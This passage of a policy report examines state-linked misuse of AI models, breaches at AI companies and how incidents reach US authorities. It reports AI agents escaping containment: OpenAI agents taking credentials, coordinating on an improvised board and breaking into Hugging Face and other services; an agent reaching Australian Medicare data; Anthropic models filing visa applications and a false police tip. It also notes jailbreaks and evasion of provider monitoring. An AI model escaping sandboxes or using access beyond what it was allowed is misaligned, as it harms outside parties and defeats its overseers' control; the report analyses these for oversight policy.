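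OpenAI's June report contains much less actionable information. In one of the two Chinese clusters it describes, users posed as Americans on X and complained that data centres were raising household electricity bills. They wrote to ChatGPT in Chinese and asked for comments and comic strips in English, which they posted alongside links to genuine news stories. OpenAI judged that they probably worked for a private Chinese technology company that had provincial governments as clients. It did not name the company, and it found no evidence that the campaign had spread meaningfully beyond its own accounts.

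A US agency could do little beyond warning X, because Americans can legally complain about data centres and the people running the campaign were probably in China. X may not need the warning, since it had apparently already suspended a group of accounts tied to the report's other campaign without OpenAI's help.

The more useful lead concerns Li Ying, a Chinese dissident known as Teacher Li, whom the same cluster tried to harass. His X account publishes news censored in China. OpenAI had previously caught a person associated with Chinese law enforcement targeting him, and the Chinese police unit in Anthropic's report also monitored his account. Each company saw only the activity on its own service. An agency with both sets of records could look for shared addresses, working hours or templates, and could tell Li how many teams seemed to be following him.

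In the Iranian warship case, an agency could act without catching anyone. The user had Claude help compile targeting handbooks on US naval forces from public information. The handbooks included a list of personnel taken from the captions of military photographs, the identifiers that ships and aircraft broadcast, and websites that revealed naval movements. The user also collected known flaws in satellite terminals and other shipboard equipment. The Navy could remove the captions, warn the people named in them and check whether its ships had the flawed equipment.

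To do that well, it would need to see the user's files and Claude's answers. The emergency exception in the Stored Communications Act might let Anthropic hand those over, since the user wanted advice on targeting warships in a year when the United States and Iran were at war. Anthropic has not said which legal basis it used.

### When the evidence is a spy's own boast

The Russian campaign in OpenAI's October report shows why an agency should be careful even with detailed logs. The operators used ChatGPT mainly to write reports to their superiors, in which they claimed to have impersonated a regional education authority in Peru and persuaded schools to hold events featuring Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whose movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. A Peruvian outlet did report one such event, and a Polish news story about it prompted a far-right member of the European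 Parliament to suggest an entry ban on Bandera's supporters, according to KJZZ's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026).

Other claims were false. According to CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation*, the operators asked ChatGPT to find events in the target countries that they could take credit for. OpenAI could not confirm some of the other claims in the reports, including an alleged attempt to spread fake "leaked" recordings in Bolivia. It still rated the campaign five on the Breakout Scale, a six-point measure of how far an influence operation spreads. This was higher than its rating for any campaign it had previously disrupted. The rating is based partly on politicians' responses, which outsiders can check.

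A government could learn more by talking to the people involved. The campaign ran a front called the Social Research Center, which hired staff in Latin America who apparently did not know they were working for Russians. Those employees produced much of its published research, according to Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*. They would know who recruited them, who gave them instructions and how they were paid. In OpenAI's August case, online traces suggested that a few real people in Israel had represented the supposed institute. OpenAI could not work out how they were connected to the users in Russia, but Israeli investigators could ask them.

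### Companies without a comparable record

Meta has for years published reports on covert networks it removes from Facebook and Instagram. These reports are useful evidence about social media, but they contain little information about who misuses Meta's AI models. xAI, which makes the Grok models, and the main Chinese developers are not known to publish regular reports like those from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They may still publish individual cases or report misuse to governments privately.

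A developer that releases its model weights also has less to report. Once people run the model on their own computers, the developer has no logs of what they ask it. Meta has released the weights of many models, and so have DeepSeek, Alibaba and other Chinese companies. A developer can still monitor its own chatbot or paid service, but state users who want privacy can run the model themselves.

Chinese developers have another reason to stay silent. A Chinese police bureau that uses a Chinese model is a customer, and it may have bought the service for surveillance. Outsiders know little about such customers, and some of what they know comes from Anthropic, an American competitor. Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded some of their users' requests to Claude. It says the requests included surveillance footage uploaded by a user probably linked to the Chinese military,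 and work by engineers building a case-management system for the police. Anthropic made these claims as part of a wider dispute with both companies over distillation, so its account needs independent confirmation.

### Why the case counts mislead

Adding up the published cases doesn't show whether China abuses AI more than Russia does, or whether spies use Claude more than Gemini, because the companies count cases differently. Anthropic gave one label to three Iranian propaganda bodies and another to two Iranian security units with 16 accounts between them. OpenAI did not disclose how many accounts were involved in its October campaigns. A company that divided the same activity into more cases would appear to have a bigger problem.

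The published cases are not typical either. Anthropic describes those in its September report as the most notable and novel it has found. In a separate study, Anthropic drew on 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. Most readers will never learn about most of those accounts individually, or how many had links to a state.

The published record also omits abuse that nobody detects. One activist hacker in Anthropic's report used only stolen access keys for a month, so the traffic blended in with that of the keys' owners, and a spy could do the same. The platform that virus researchers used to reach Claude concealed their requests by using a service under which Anthropic keeps no record of content. Its operator regained access within days of the May ban and sent other companies' models the requests that Claude was likely to refuse. A company that banned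 this operator again might count a second case without having found anyone new.

When users spread their work over several models, a count of published cases can be too high or too low. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reported a growing number of such users, including a Russian operation that used ChatGPT to write prompts apparently meant for another company's video model. That operation could be counted twice if both companies published it, or missed if each saw only a harmless-looking half of the work.

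Some state users will never appear in an American company's logs. According to OpenAI, China's strategy for "cyber special operations" emphasises open-weight Chinese models that officials run locally. The Malian interception system also runs on local models. Anthropic's ban cut off the programming help the consultant was getting, but the system kept working.

The choice of countries is also skewed. OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their services in China or Russia, and Anthropic also blocks Iran. Users there break the rules just by logging in, which gives investigators a reason to look at them. A Western intelligence agency with a contract is a paying customer, and most companies would probably not write up a customer like that in a threat report. The UAE and Mali cases show that Anthropic will name governments outside the usual four, but two cases are too few to show how hard it looks for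 misuse by such governments.

Counting every state-linked account as misuse would overstate the amount of misuse. Anthropic searched 30 days of activity associated with what it calls "adversarial state institutions" and found about 35 separate research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

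## Breaches of AI companies: what was reported and what was not

AI companies publish much more about misconduct by their customers than about break-ins at the companies themselves. The table lists six publicly known cases. In three of them, the public first heard from journalists or prosecutors. It is clear in only three of the six that the breached company told a government office.

| Case | What the intruder got | Suspect | When the company found out | Government report | How the public heard |
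|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, early 2023 | Design details from a staff forum | A private individual, in the executives' view | By April 2023 | None | The New York Times, July 2024 |
| Google, 2022–23 | Thousands of pages of confidential documents | Linwei Ding, an employee | December 2023 | Yes, apparently within weeks | Prosecutors, March 2024 |
| OpenAI, 2024 | Nothing, according to OpenAI | SweetSpecter, a group thought to be in China | May 2024, from a tip | Not stated | OpenAI, October 2024 |
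| Hugging Face, 2024 | Possibly some users' stored credentials | Nobody named | 2024 | Yes | Hugging Face |
| Anthropic, April 2026 | Use of an unreleased model | Members of a private online forum | By April 21 | Not stated | Bloomberg |
| Hugging Face, July 2026 | Some internal datasets and credentials | Unknown at first, then OpenAI's agents | The week of July 13 | Yes, by July 16 | Hugging Face |

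### OpenAI's forum, 2023

Two unnamed people told The New York Times that a hacker got into OpenAI's messaging system and copied details from a forum where staff discussed the company's latest technology, but did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its models. The article, which also ran as The Star's *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024), disclosed that the Times was suing OpenAI over copyright. OpenAI did not dispute the story in its comment to the press. A spokesperson said the company had told its board and employees and had "identified and fixed the underlying security issue", according to Fox Business' *Hacker accessed OpenAI's internal AI details in 2023 breach*.

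The two sources said that OpenAI's executives kept the breach from the public because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners. The sources also said that the executives did not call the FBI. They took the hacker for someone acting privately, with "no known ties" to any foreign state, and so saw no threat to national security.

The executives may have had good evidence that the hacker was acting alone. A teenager who boasts about a break-in, for example, is a different sort of suspect from someone who quietly reads a forum for weeks. But neither the Times's sources nor the spokesperson explained why the executives thought so, and "no known ties" may only mean that OpenAI knew of none. A company can study an intruder's network addresses and working hours, but it usually can't tell whether the same person has broken into other companies or sells documents to a foreign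 intelligence service. The FBI or an intelligence agency might know. OpenAI's executives decided who the hacker was without help from these agencies, and that conclusion was a reason they didn't ask for it.

Even if OpenAI was right that the hacker was a private individual, that was a weak reason not to call the FBI. Breaking into a company's computers is a crime even when a private individual does it, and the FBI routinely investigates such crimes. A lone hacker can also sell what they have taken, or post it where any government can read it. The lack of stolen customer data did not settle whether to call the FBI either, since OpenAI could have reported the breach in confidence.

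In OpenAI's defence, few people in early 2023 thought of a chatbot company's design discussions as a matter of national security. Even in June 2024, Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, told the Times that her company's latest technology would probably not be hugely harmful in someone else's hands. The FBI might also have done nothing with the complaint. Some of OpenAI's staff were more worried. Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI later dismissed, wrote to the board about the risk of Chinese theft.

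The Times published its story about 15 months after the executives told their staff. Companies often delete old logs, so an investigator who first heard of the breach from the newspaper might have found little left to examine.

### Google and Linwei Ding

Google did go to law enforcement about a theft by an insider, and it already knew who the suspect was. Linwei Ding was a software engineer it had hired in 2019. According to the indictment made public in March 2024, he began copying confidential files to a personal account in May 2022 and continued for about a year. Google noticed only in December 2023, after he uploaded more files while in China. He told a company investigator that he wanted a record of his own work, and signed a statement that he had deleted the material.

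Later that month Google learned that Ding had presented himself to investors in Beijing as the head of a start-up. The FBI searched his home on January 6, 2024. When the indictment became public, Google said that it had "quickly referred the case to law enforcement" but gave no date. Detection had taken about a year and a half, but the referral cannot have taken long, because the search came about five weeks after the December upload.

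A San Francisco jury convicted Ding on January 29, 2026, after three hours of deliberation, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026). The jury found him guilty of seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage, which means stealing them to benefit a foreign government. The U.S. Attorney's Office press release *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage* still reports that verdict, but Judge Vince Chhabria later set aside the seven espionage counts. He found that the evidence did not establish that Ding knew or intended that his actions would benefit the Chinese government during the relevant period, according to Business Today (2026).

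There was considerable evidence of a Chinese connection. Ding had founded a company in China, Zhisuan, that proposed to train large AI models, and prosecutors said its documents indicated plans to copy Google's computing platform and improve it for China's needs. He had also applied to a talent programme sponsored by the Chinese government. The seven trade-secret convictions stood, and on September 1 Chhabria sentenced him for them to one day less than 12 months in prison, followed by two years of supervised release (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). Ding must also pay Google about $189,000 for its losses.

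The government had a named suspect and his devices, but in an 11-day trial it still could not prove to the judge's satisfaction that Ding had meant to help a state. OpenAI's executives had ruled out a state connection in 2023 with much less evidence. A criminal court requires more certainty than an agency needs before it warns other companies. Google, however, did not have to settle whether Beijing was involved before reporting Ding, because it had a suspect and a list of missing documents, and stealing trade secrets is a crime whoever benefits.

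### The emails to OpenAI's staff, 2024

OpenAI learned of its next known case in May 2024, when a "credible source" told the company that the source's security team had seen a group called SweetSpecter sending malicious emails to some of OpenAI's employees, according to OpenAI's *SweetSpecter* (2024). The senders posed as ChatGPT users who needed help. Anyone who opened the attachment would have seen what looked like a list of error messages while the file installed software that gave the attackers control of the computer.

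OpenAI did not identify the source, as The Washington Times (2024) noted. The most likely candidate is Proofpoint, a company that filters email for other businesses. OpenAI's report credits Proofpoint with supplying the picture of the email. In May 2024, Proofpoint had published a note on a campaign that used the same malware against fewer than ten people, all apparently connected to one leading American AI organisation, which it did not name. This evidence is circumstantial, and other security firms could also have seen the emails. The phrase "their security team" suggests a company more than a government agency, but the source could be either.

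OpenAI contacted the employees it believed the group had targeted and found that its existing defences had kept the emails out of their corporate inboxes. The group had also emailed personal addresses, which OpenAI's own filters would not normally screen, and OpenAI does not explain in the report what happened to those emails. Its conclusion that the attempt failed is therefore better supported for work accounts than for personal ones.

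After the tip, OpenAI examined the internet infrastructure behind the emails, found ChatGPT accounts using it to research software flaws and get help with code, and banned them. Without the tip, OpenAI might have treated those accounts as unrelated or missed them altogether, because it could see from its own logs what people asked ChatGPT but not who was sending malware to its staff.

OpenAI made the case public on October 9, 2024, about five months after the tip (Fiegerman, 2024, *OpenAI says China-linked group tried to phish its employees*). The company credited "industry partners" with helping to identify the attempts. It named no government agency, although it said SweetSpecter was sending similar emails to governments around the world at the same time. Those governments could have used the addresses and malware samples. OpenAI may have passed them on, or it may have assumed that whoever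 sent the tip had already done so.

OpenAI was also careful about attribution. It called SweetSpecter a "suspected China-based adversary" and relied on its source for the judgement that the banned accounts probably belonged to the group. It did not tie the group to the Chinese government or claim that a Chinese agency had sent the emails, though newspapers wrote about Beijing's interest in American AI secrets and the targets were consistent with that interest.

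### Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it withheld from general release because of its hacking ability. Selected organisations could use it to find and fix weaknesses in software. According to a Bloomberg report that SiliconANGLE (2026) summarised on April 22, a small group from a private online forum gained access to the model on the day of the announcement and had used it regularly since. Bloomberg's source supported the claim with screenshots and a live demonstration.

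Fortune (2026) reported that one member of the group worked for a contractor to Anthropic, which helped the group gain access. The group then guessed where to find the model, using information about Anthropic's past practices that other hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training start-up. The group reportedly did not use the model for cyberattacks.

Anthropic said it was investigating "a report claiming unauthorized access" through a supplier's systems. It seems to have heard about the problem from outside, though the wording does not prove it. Bloomberg reported that the group still had access when its story appeared, so after two weeks Anthropic had either not noticed the users or not managed to shut them out. The Next Web reported that the company had no evidence that the activity had spread to its core systems, so the case seems to have involved unauthorised use of a model rather than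 theft of its weights.

None of the Anthropic statements that these outlets quote mentions a report to a government. One government document on the case is *Anthropic Claude Mythos* (2026), a bulletin from Cal-CSIC, California's state cybersecurity centre. It cites Reuters for the access and Anthropic for the fact that the company had since revoked it. The centre could have learned this from Anthropic directly or from the company's statement in the press. Anthropic may also have told federal agencies privately, since some of them had a close interest in what Mythos could do.

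The public accounts do not connect the forum group to any state, but a foreign intelligence service could use a contractor's access in the same way and would have no reason to show a journalist. The Mercor detail also weakens the case for keeping quiet about small breaches. Facts about how Anthropic organised its systems probably looked harmless compared with model weights or customer records, but they helped somebody find a model that Anthropic had tried to keep out of reach. The design discussions that OpenAI lost in 2023 could have been similarly useful to an intruder planning a second intrusion, and it is hard for one company to judge that risk from the inside.

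### Hugging Face, July 2026

Hugging Face reported its intrusion without knowing who was responsible. It had done much the same in 2024, when it suspected that someone had accessed credentials stored in Spaces, the part of its platform where users run small applications. It told law enforcement and data protection authorities, according to TechRadar's *Hugging Face reveals "unauthorized access" to AI model hosting platform*.

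The 2026 case involved two companies, each of which held part of the story. The reporting went as follows:

- **July 4.** OpenAI dealt with an outage that its own AI agents had caused in an internal software service during training. It revoked the credentials the agents had taken, patched the flaw they had used and told the software's maker, according to Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, which is based on a talk that OpenAI gave in August.
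- **July 16.** Hugging Face published Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). It described a break-in by an autonomous AI system over a weekend and said that it had reported the incident to "law enforcement agencies". OpenAI got in touch to ask whether it was affected itself.
- **July 19.** OpenAI identified a further attack on its internal service and began revoking more credentials.
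- **July 20.** OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some Hugging Face credentials that it had found during its investigation. Hugging Face replied that it had already cancelled them, because the intruder had used them. OpenAI then realised that its own agents were the intruder.
- **July 21.** OpenAI announced publicly that its models were responsible.
- **July 28.** OpenAI added that its models had also used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services during the incident. It said it was notifying the owners of such services directly.
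- **August 26.** OpenAI published a fuller account, and METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, published its findings on the agents' behaviour.

Hugging Face had no suspect when it went to the police. It wrote that it did not know whether the attacker had used a commercial model with its safeguards defeated or a freely available model with none. Neither was the case. The models were running inside OpenAI, which had reduced their safeguards for a test. If Hugging Face had waited until it knew who was responsible, it would have had to wait for another company to check its own logs. Publishing gave OpenAI a reason to contact it, although the two companies did not combine their evidence until four days later.

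OpenAI's first announcement left some of this out. OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team had "discovered this anomalous activity internally" and that Hugging Face was already containing the attack when the two teams connected. Both statements fit the later timeline, but they did not tell readers in July that OpenAI had found suspicious activity without connecting it to Hugging Face, and made the connection only when it asked for help with credentials. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* also reported that the two companies gave materially different accounts of how the agents had got in. An agency with only one of those accounts could have started looking in the wrong place.

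#### What OpenAI told the government

OpenAI's July announcement and its updates mention no report to any authority. According to Business Standard, a spokesperson said the company had communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities and been transparent with them. One unnamed person said OpenAI had been in contact with the US government since learning of the breach. Another said OpenAI had briefed the Trump administration before going public, according to The Spokesman-Review's *ChatGPT owner says AI acted on its own*.

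If OpenAI made the connection on July 20 and published on July 21, it had only about a day to brief officials on its role before publishing. It could have told them earlier about the trouble on its own network, but these statements don't give a date or name an agency. *White House monitoring after OpenAI models escaped containment* (Revell, 2026) reported that the White House was monitoring the incident by July 23. The FBI declined to comment, according to *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?* (Combs, 2026). So there is reasonable evidence that someone in government heard promptly, but outsiders can't tell who, or how much they heard.

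Congress did not get a clear answer either. Representative Greg Casar (2026) sent OpenAI questions on August 10 and received a reply on August 31. In a second letter, dated September 2, he complained that the company had still not said whether it had shared information with law enforcement or any government agency: "Your response names none." This seems inconsistent with the spokesperson's comment in July. OpenAI may have made a report and preferred not to identify the recipient in a letter to Congress, but it could have confirmed the report without naming the office. A Senate subcommittee had also opened an inquiry into OpenAI by September 10, when Axios' *Scoop* (2026) revealed it.

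Casar writes in his letter that, according to the published investigations, OpenAI's agents first got past the company's barrier to the internet on May 26, weeks before the break-in. OpenAI's security systems flagged suspicious activity on June 27 and again on July 5, but the company allowed the evaluations to continue. In early July, OpenAI reported the flaw to the software's maker, which could fix it. The public record does not show whether OpenAI told anyone in government then.

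An earlier report to the government might not have protected Hugging Face. In early July nobody knew where the agents would go next, and an official could have done little except ask OpenAI to stop the tests, which OpenAI could have done without being asked. The earlier warnings would still have helped an agency understand the later attack. When Hugging Face reported an AI-driven intruder of unknown origin, a government office that already knew about agents escaping at OpenAI could have suggested calling OpenAI first. California's AI law did not require OpenAI to report the incident, according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*.

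The reported size of the incident also changed after the first disclosures. Casar cites the August findings that roughly 1,200 agents had coordinated through an improvised message board and that some 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face. He objects that the outside investigators had six days of supervised access and could examine only the period from June 26 to July 13. His letter argues that OpenAI should release the logs. The date limits matter whether or not one agrees, because they exclude both the first escape in May and the activity that OpenAI was still finding on July 19.

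After OpenAI admitted responsibility, The Record could not establish whether Hugging Face would withdraw its complaint to law enforcement. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risks, told KQED that if a foreign state had deliberately done the same things, people would probably call it espionage and expect an indictment or sanctions. On July 16, the evidence at Hugging Face was consistent with either OpenAI or a foreign state being responsible, which is a good argument for reporting an intrusion before anyone has established who did it.

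### Claims of thefts that nobody reported

Some people believe that China has already stolen much more from American AI companies than these cases suggest. The best-known version of this view comes from Gladstone AI, which advises the US government on AI risks. Its report *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) argues that security at the leading developers falls far short of what they would need to withstand a determined attack by a hostile state. According to TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*, the report also holds that neither the developers nor their data centres could stop such an attacker from stealing model weights.

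Those are claims about what an attacker could do. War on the Rocks goes further in its summary of the report, writing that Chinese human and signals intelligence "probably already provide access" to valuable secrets, including model weights. It gives no company, model or date. The statement is an estimate of what a capable intelligence service has probably managed, which someone could reasonably make without knowing of any theft, so it does not belong with the six cases in the table.

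Gladstone relies partly on unnamed insiders. People who describe their employer's weak security have good reasons to stay anonymous, and War on the Rocks credits the firm with extraordinary access. But a reader can't check whether several insiders saw the same problem or repeated the same rumour, or whether a company fixed the problem years ago. Gladstone also wants the government to take AI security much more seriously, so it has a reason to present the most alarming account. The details it withholds may be strong evidence for officials who have seen them, but they are weak evidence for everyone else.

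Edouard Harris, one of the firm's founders, told The Washington Times (2024) a story he had heard from an insider. A security official at an unnamed AI company had supposedly told a worker that the company was not worried about Chinese theft, because no model resembling its own had appeared in China. The story is worth taking seriously for the reasoning it describes, but it passed through several people before it reached the newspaper, so the official may have said something more sensible.

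The absence of a copied model from public rankings is very weak evidence against theft by a government. A government could use a stolen model privately, or study it for ideas that would be hard to recognise in a later product. It would have little reason to enter the model in a public ranking and alert the victim. The absence is some evidence against theft by a company, which might well want to sell a competitor's model.

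The confirmed cases make it plausible that some thefts remain unknown, perhaps even to the companies concerned. Google took about a year and a half to notice that Ding was copying files from its network under his own name. OpenAI needed an outside tip to learn that someone was writing to its staff, and unauthorized users apparently had access to a restricted Anthropic model for two weeks. A patient intelligence service would presumably be harder to detect than an engineer with a side business or a group of enthusiasts on a forum. None of this establishes that any particular developer has lost its weights.

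## Who receives reports and what they ask for

An American AI company that finds an intruder in its network would normally call the FBI or CISA, which have taken reports of break-ins for years. It is less clear whom to call when one of the company's own test models has filled in a visa form on a government website. After several such cases came to light in the summer and autumn of 2026, more offices asked to hear from developers. Most of what they ask for concerns misbehaving models, so a company with a foreign spy in its systems has gained less guidance than the announcements might suggest.

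### The FBI and CISA

A company can reach the FBI by phoning a field office or filling in a form at the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center. Phoning is usually better, because the centre receives hundreds of thousands of complaints a year, many about fraud, and a developer's report of odd network traffic could sit among them for some time. A field agent can open an investigation, ask other companies to preserve records and seek warrants. The FBI can also compare the intruder with groups it already tracks and arrest people, as it did with Linwei Ding.

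The remit of the Justice Department's AI task force, which includes the FBI, includes misuse of AI by foreign states. Its stated purpose fits state-linked account abuse better than that of any other federal body. But Bracewell lists six tasks that the founding memorandum assigns to it, and collecting reports from companies is not among them. One task is to "deconflict" investigations, which means keeping different parts of the department from interfering with each other's work. Prosecutors who want to open an AI case should tell the task force when it asks. The department evidently expects that two of its offices may work on the same events.

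CISA takes reports online, by email and by phone. Its staff can help a company work out how an attacker got in, examine malware and warn other organisations without naming the victim, but they cannot arrest anyone. A 2016 presidential directive gave the FBI the lead in pursuing attackers and CISA's parent department the lead in helping victims. It also required whichever agency heard first to notify the others, so a developer's report to either one should reach both.

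A bank or a power company also has a federal agency assigned to its sector, with staff who know the business. AI developers had no equivalent in August 2026, when *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (Johnson, 2026) described a report that urged the government to create one, with CISA as the lead agency for protecting models and data centres. Designating AI as a critical infrastructure sector would give developers access to a range of federal services, and presumably to a contact office whose staff understand AI models.

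### CAISSI, the NSA and the White House

CAISI's relationship with developers grew out of testing. In August 2024 its predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to major new models before and after release. NIST presented them as agreements on evaluation and safety research, and its announcement did not mention reporting break-ins. But CAISI's staff already talk to the developers' engineers, can interpret a long transcript of an agent's actions, and can check whether another company's model behaves the same way.

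CAISSI has few staff, and they can't investigate crimes. Its annual budget is $15 million, against almost $90 million for its British counterpart, according to *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*, a commentary in the Slovenian newspaper Delo. It may also be less separate from the White House than its place in the Commerce Department implies. The Associated Press reported in November 2026 that CAISSI officials had recently begun reporting informally to a White House office (PBS News, *AP sources*, 2026). A company that tells CAISSI something in confidence may have to assume that the White House will hear it too.

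The NSA's Super Intelligence Security Center appears to be the renamed AI Security Center, which the agency set up in September 2023. Industrial Cyber's *New NSA guidance identifies need to update AI systems* described the center's original job as detecting and countering weaknesses in AI systems and building partnerships with industry, national laboratories and some foreign partners. The NSA is the recipient most likely to recognise a foreign intelligence service from a few technical traces, because it monitors foreign networks, but it may not be able to tell the company what it recognised.

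Some companies report directly to the White House. Officials there can do little with a list of network addresses except pass it to an agency, but they can act for or against a company in ways that an FBI agent cannot. In June 2026 the government imposed export controls that led Anthropic to take its models offline. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports that, according to the White House, the trouble began when it learned that an entity abroad with direct ties to the Chinese Communist Party had access to Mythos. Reports of state-linked abuse contain the same sort of information about who is using a model.

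### Lost and duplicated reports

Each of these offices wants different information. FBI agents need evidence they can use in court. CISA needs traces that other companies can search for, while CAISI is mainly interested in what a model did and why. A developer that reports one break-in to all three may have to write three different reports, and an official who reads two of them may think they describe separate incidents. The Hugging Face attack could easily have caused this mistake, since OpenAI and Hugging Face each held part of the evidence.

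Informal reports are easier to lose because an analyst who mentions a suspicious account to an agency contact may leave no record that anyone else can find, and the contact may change jobs. At a NIST workshop in May 2026, participants asked for common incident report formats, consistent terms and stronger contract provisions on who must notify whom, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*. NIST plans to examine what its reporting guidance needs to cover for AI incidents, according to MeriTalk. A common format therefore probably won't be ready soon.

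A report can also end up with the wrong people. In autumn 2026 hackers apparently broke into an FBI database that police forces across the country use, and into a system for analysing public information that the CIA shares with the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. Business Standard's *Hackers reportedly breach US Air Force's flagship cloud computing platform* relays news of both breaches and cites officials who said the second had not affected classified material. Neither system is known to have held reports from AI developers. But Jay Clayton, the director of that office, also runs the Super Intelligence Force, so a company might reasonably ask where his staff would store a report describing its weaknesses.

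Congress is usually the last to learn of an incident and asks for the most information. After Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had reached outside systems during tests, Representative Greg Casar wrote to the company in August. In a follow-up letter, he again asked whether anyone at Anthropic or Irregular, the security firm involved in the tests, had noticed anomalous activity before July 23, a question he said Anthropic had not addressed. He also asked whether anyone had collected the network logs and who was responsible for reading them. An agency would want the same answers, but a letter from one member of Congress does not oblige a company to give them.

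### Test models on government systems

Until the autumn, the White House had shown little interest in a formal procedure. Its framework for overseeing advanced models, presented to companies in early August 2026, had no process for publicly reporting incidents that occur before a model's release. Axios' *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* reports that people at the meeting could not scan or photograph the document, and the few industry figures involved were essentially working from memory. It was also unclear how companies should approach the government.

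In June, an OpenAI agent gained access to data from Services Australia, which runs the country's Medicare health scheme, and from three other systems. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the Australian government in September, according to UA.News' *Australia to consider mandatory reporting of AI incidents*, which relays The Guardian's reporting. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the privacy consequences minor and said that, on the available evidence, the agent had not obtained citizens' personal data.

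In October, Anthropic reported 20 visa applications and a false tip sent to the Philadelphia police about an unsolved murder. It had found the incidents in late September. It contacted the Super Intelligence Force and the State Department at around the same time. The police department heard in early October and complained that Anthropic had taken about two months to detect and report the tip.

| Incident | When it happened | When the developer knew | When it told the authority | Total delay |
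|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Medicare | June 2026 | August | September 10 | 84 days |
| Anthropic, false police tip | July 18 | Late September, after 72 days | Early October | About 11 weeks |
| Anthropic, visa applications | One in May, 19 in August | Late September | October 8 | Over four months for the first, five to ten weeks for the rest |

Most of the delay in Anthropic's cases came before the company knew that anything had happened. It then took perhaps a week or two to tell the State Department, and less than that to tell the police. A rule requiring companies to report immediately would have shortened only the time between discovery and report. OpenAI took longer after it knew about the Medicare access, at least ten days and possibly as many as 40. It may have spent some of that time checking what its agent had reached, but it could have told the Australian government before it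 finished checking.

Google was no faster, taking roughly four months to confirm a breach by its Gemini model in May, according to the TechRadar column by Mitiga's co-founder. The research organisation GovAI argues in *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* that existing rules don't reliably bring such incidents to light. It notes that the public learned of the recent ones from independent researchers, government evaluators, and disclosures by AI firms and the companies their agents had breached.

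None of these delays is known to have caused serious harm. The State Department said nobody had hacked its systems. The false tip may have been the worst of the three, since detectives could have spent part of those 11 weeks following it up. But an official who learns in October about something that happened in May has good reason to wonder whether there are other incidents the company has not found yet.

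### "Not optional"

The Super Intelligence Force responded on October 9 with a statement, which *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) published in full. The force said companies must immediately disclose incidents involving their models, repair the harm and cooperate with federal and state law enforcement. It called this process "a critical national security obligation" and said it was "not optional". It also told Anthropic to be fully open with the public and to help everyone affected.

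The statement cites no law. It relies on the force's mission and on a "memorandum of understanding" with the leading developers, apparently the one-page White House accord of late September 2026. The leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI signed the accord after meeting Trump. According to CBS News, they committed their companies to "four layers of controls and audits", including internal evaluations, an outside audit and a board review. *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*, in the Hindustan Times, reports that they also promised to try to keep their tools from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways.

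In the accord, companies promise to prevent incidents like the visa applications, but not to report them. Delo points out that it requires no notice to regulators and sets no reporting deadlines. It is also voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding", but courts are unlikely to enforce it. The accord has six corporate signatories, whereas Curi and colleagues write that the October demand applies to all AI companies. That would include small developers that never went to the White House or agreed to the accord.

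The force did not spell out any penalties either. Scott Kupor, one of its vice chairs, says it will work with the Justice Department, the Federal Trade Commission and the Securities and Exchange Commission to apply existing criminal and civil law (The News, *Scott Kupor reveals how the 'Super Intelligence' task force will push AI*). Legal experts doubt this will be easy, because Congress and the courts developed anti-hacking and product-liability law without AI models in mind. A more basic difficulty is that product-liability law makes a company pay for harm its product causes, and the visa applications caused very little. It doesn't generally punish a company for not reporting something that harmed nobody. Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, expects arguments over who should pay when there is real damage.

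Clayton seemed to concede that the law did not yet require reporting. On October 17, eight days after the statement, he cited the visa applications as a reason the force was considering mandatory reporting, according to MeriTalk. "If your product does that, you are responsible," he said of AI products that hack websites.

The statement still matters because four senior officials signed it, including the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission and a Pentagon under-secretary. Companies that want government contracts or export licences, or want to avoid trouble with the government, have reason to comply even when no statute requires it. But each company has to guess what would satisfy the demand. The statement does not define an incident or specify what a report should contain, and "immediately" could mean within an hour of the first alarm or after an investigation has settled the facts.

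### Emil Michael's reporting system

At its first formal meeting, on October 15, the force assigned Emil Michael, the Pentagon under-secretary, to work out those details. His system should give the government early warning of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other problems, according to Stan. A jailbreak uses prompts to get around a model's safeguards, as the operators of the 2025 campaign did. The force also adopted its charter at the meeting, which started a 120-day period for deciding how the government should handle AI, ending in mid-February 2027. The officials did not discuss any new laws or rules.

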